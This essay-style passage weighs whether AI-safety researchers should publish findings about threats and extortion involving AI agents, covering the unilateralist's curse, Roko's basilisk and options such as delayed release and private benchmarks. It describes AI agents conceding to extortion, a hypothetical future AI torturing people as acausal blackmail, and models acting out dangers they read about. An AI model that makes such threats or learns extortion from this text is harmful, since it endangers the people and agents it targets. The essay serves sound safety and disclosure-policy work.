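Keeping a finding secret can still help when others are certain to rediscover it, because the delay gives developers time to prepare. Nonlinear's notes suggest asking how much harm the information could do and how many people already have it or soon will. If it is dangerous but widely known, they recommend controlling its use instead of its spread. Most people already know how to write a blackmail email, so a company would do better to limit what its agents can send than to worry about who reads about blackmail.

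### The case for keeping some findings private

AI models may act out the dangers they read about, so *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses whether anyone who thinks of a new danger should tell only people well placed to do something about it.

The post concludes that most discussion can stay public, but suggests privacy for dangers that nobody has discussed publicly, that are hard to spot without special knowledge, or that would be exceptionally horrific. By this standard, researchers can write freely about email blackmail. A detailed new method for making an agent's threats credible would be a good candidate for privacy. Threats of astronomical suffering might be too, although the argument in *ASI Already Knows About Torture* implies that they are not hard to spot.

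The post's author finds it implausible that people have already published all the important dangers, because descriptions of what AI could do become more realistic as AI advances. An account of biological risks written today can include technologies that nobody was discussing in the early 2000s. Likewise, a paper about extorting agents that already have budgets and payment tools could be much more useful to a criminal than anything Schelling wrote.

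The post's evidence is limited, because Hu and colleagues used far more text than a small group of authors could write and post-training removed most of the effect. The post acknowledges that keeping research private would cut off researchers outside the major organisations and forgo the corrections that public forums provide. It suggests testing whether the effect extends to obscure dangers, particularly those involving extreme suffering. People who study these dangers have kept many of their most worrying ideas private, so existing models have probably not been trained on them.

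### When any one person can publish

Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

With twenty researchers it would be about 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when nobody is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone, and that member is more likely to be badly wrong in a larger group.

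The calculation assumes that the researchers make mistakes independently. If they all share the same blind spot, the chance of publication could be as low as 10%, but then consulting one another won't help.

A careful researcher can correct for the curse on her own. If she wants to publish and the result is still secret, she should consider that everyone else who found it may have decided against publishing, which suggests that she is too optimistic. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each of the ten researchers would have to reduce her own chance of a mistake to about 1%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly argues that whether the curse affects agents depends on how they reason.

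This extra caution will rarely keep a beneficial result secret if there really are ten researchers. Suppose it makes each of them publish such a result only 30% of the time. Somebody will still publish it 97% of the time. But if only one researcher has the result, it will stay secret 70% of the time. A researcher therefore needs at least a rough idea of how many others have found it.

The researchers could also vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six of the ten vote to publish a harmful result is about 0.015%. But they can't vote on a finding without knowing what it is, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that they may disagree about whether to share that information at all. Giving everyone a veto would be a mistake, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial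 paper, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

Other fields have coordinated. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to ask outsiders for advice. Conferences and journals could do the same for experiments that reveal how to extort money from widely used agents.

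Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that other pressures may have made earlier scholars too deferential. If researchers already avoid studying threats because the subject seems disreputable or frightening, an occasional unilateral publication could bring the field closer to the right amount of openness.

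### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy deprives researchers of criticism. According to Nonlinear's notes, ideas kept from critics are likely to be bad, and people in closed projects may settle technical disputes through office politics. This is a serious problem for defences against threats, because the first outsider to examine a secret defence may be an extortionist. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that an algorithm for safe Pareto improvements needs reworking. If a company had developed that algorithm in secret, an extortionist might have been the first to discover its flaw.

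Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about threats had the same result. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he argued that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but hadn't worked to bring it into existence. The AI would never need to send a message, because people could work out the threat for themselves. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put people in danger.

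Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, was furious. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes his reply, in which he called Roko an idiot and told him that a superintelligence that might blackmail you has a motive to follow through only if you think about it in detail. This is essentially Schelling's defence of ignorance. Yudkowsky then banned the subject from the forum for several years.

Most users who discussed the argument had rejected it. Once the AI existed, torturing people for their past decisions would use up resources and gain it nothing. But the ban had "the opposite of its intended effect", according to LessWrong, because it led other websites to cover the story. Some of their writers assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because the forum's users believed it.

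*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post about threats that involve no communication, reproduces Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He also thought an AI would prefer that people believe the threat without it having to use resources to carry it out. He was reluctant to write even this much, because a reader who learns why an argument fails may see how to repair it. He thought experts should never discuss a real information hazard, even to explain why a particular version doesn't work.

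That rule would leave frightened people without an answer, although an answer may not reassure them. According to the post, LessWrong's moderators hear from a worried new user about once a month, and when others explain why there is no need to worry, these users tend to ask about a special case the explanation left out.

The basilisk is weak evidence against secrecy in general, because Yudkowsky was trying to suppress something people had already read, and he did it angrily and in public. A researcher who quietly leaves a result out of a paper gives nobody a reason to look for it. Nonlinear's notes also mention that suppression becomes famous only when it fails, so nobody knows how often it backfires.

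### Between publication and silence

Researchers can also restrict a finding without hiding it from everyone.

| Option | Can extortionists read it? | Can developers read it? | Can future models learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private circulation | Only if it leaks | Only those on the list | Only if it leaks |
| Delayed release | Later | Those affected, at once | Later |
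| Exclusion from training data | Yes | Yes | Not in training, but perhaps by searching the web |
| Internal benchmark | Only if it leaks | Perhaps the results | Only if it leaks |
| Silence | No | No | No |

The Center on Long-Term Risk already uses private circulation. Much of its research on when and how to intervene is not public, but it has written summaries of earlier internal work for its collaborators and is drafting proposals for AI companies. Private circulation gets findings to people who can act on them, but it misses every developer the group doesn't know. It also makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because if a researcher shares a result with nine colleagues, any of the ten can publish it.

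Delayed release suits flaws that developers can fix. Nonlinear's notes cite the norm in computer security that nobody should publicise a vulnerability until a fix is in place. Suppose a researcher finds a wording that raises an agent's concession rate from 0.1 to 0.3, and the developer needs three months to correct it. Alice will threaten the agent at the end of each month in which she knows the wording, and the agent loses 54 on average each time. If the researcher publishes at once, the expected loss before the correction is 162. If he tells only the developer, and Alice has a 5% chance each month of finding the wording herself, the expected loss is about 16.

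A promise to publish a weakness after a fixed period gives the developer a reason to fix it quickly. This works less well when no one knows how to fix the weakness, because the delay then only postpones the harm.

Keeping a document out of training data addresses only the worry about future models. After *Consider keeping your threat models private* appeared, one reader proposed changing the software behind several AI safety forums so that authors could restrict posts to logged-in users. Developers could also agree not to train on marked documents. But news stories and summaries would repeat the main findings, and an agent with web access could look up the original. Excluding documents would also remove any helpful examples of AIs refusing to make threats. A writer could instead publish those examples widely and leave the accounts of successful extortion out of the public version.

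An organisation can keep a benchmark internal by not sharing its test questions, as the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to do with its benchmark on safe Pareto improvements. A US executive order offers a precedent in a related field. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a classified threshold for deciding which models it covers.

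Some benchmarks might do more good if they are published than if they are kept private. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists abilities that could help an AI avoid conflict, such as finding solutions that benefit everyone and designing safeguards like surrogate goals. Training models to score well on tests of these abilities might make them safer, though some of the same skills could help an agent bargain aggressively. A public test of how much money a model can extort would be a much worse target for developers to train towards.

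Hiding the questions doesn't help if the organisation publishes an agent's exact concession rate. The organisation could instead give that figure to the developer and publish only whether the corrected agent's rate is below the threshold at which threats become profitable. If it is, Alice would learn that threatening the agent is unprofitable, which the developer wants her to know.
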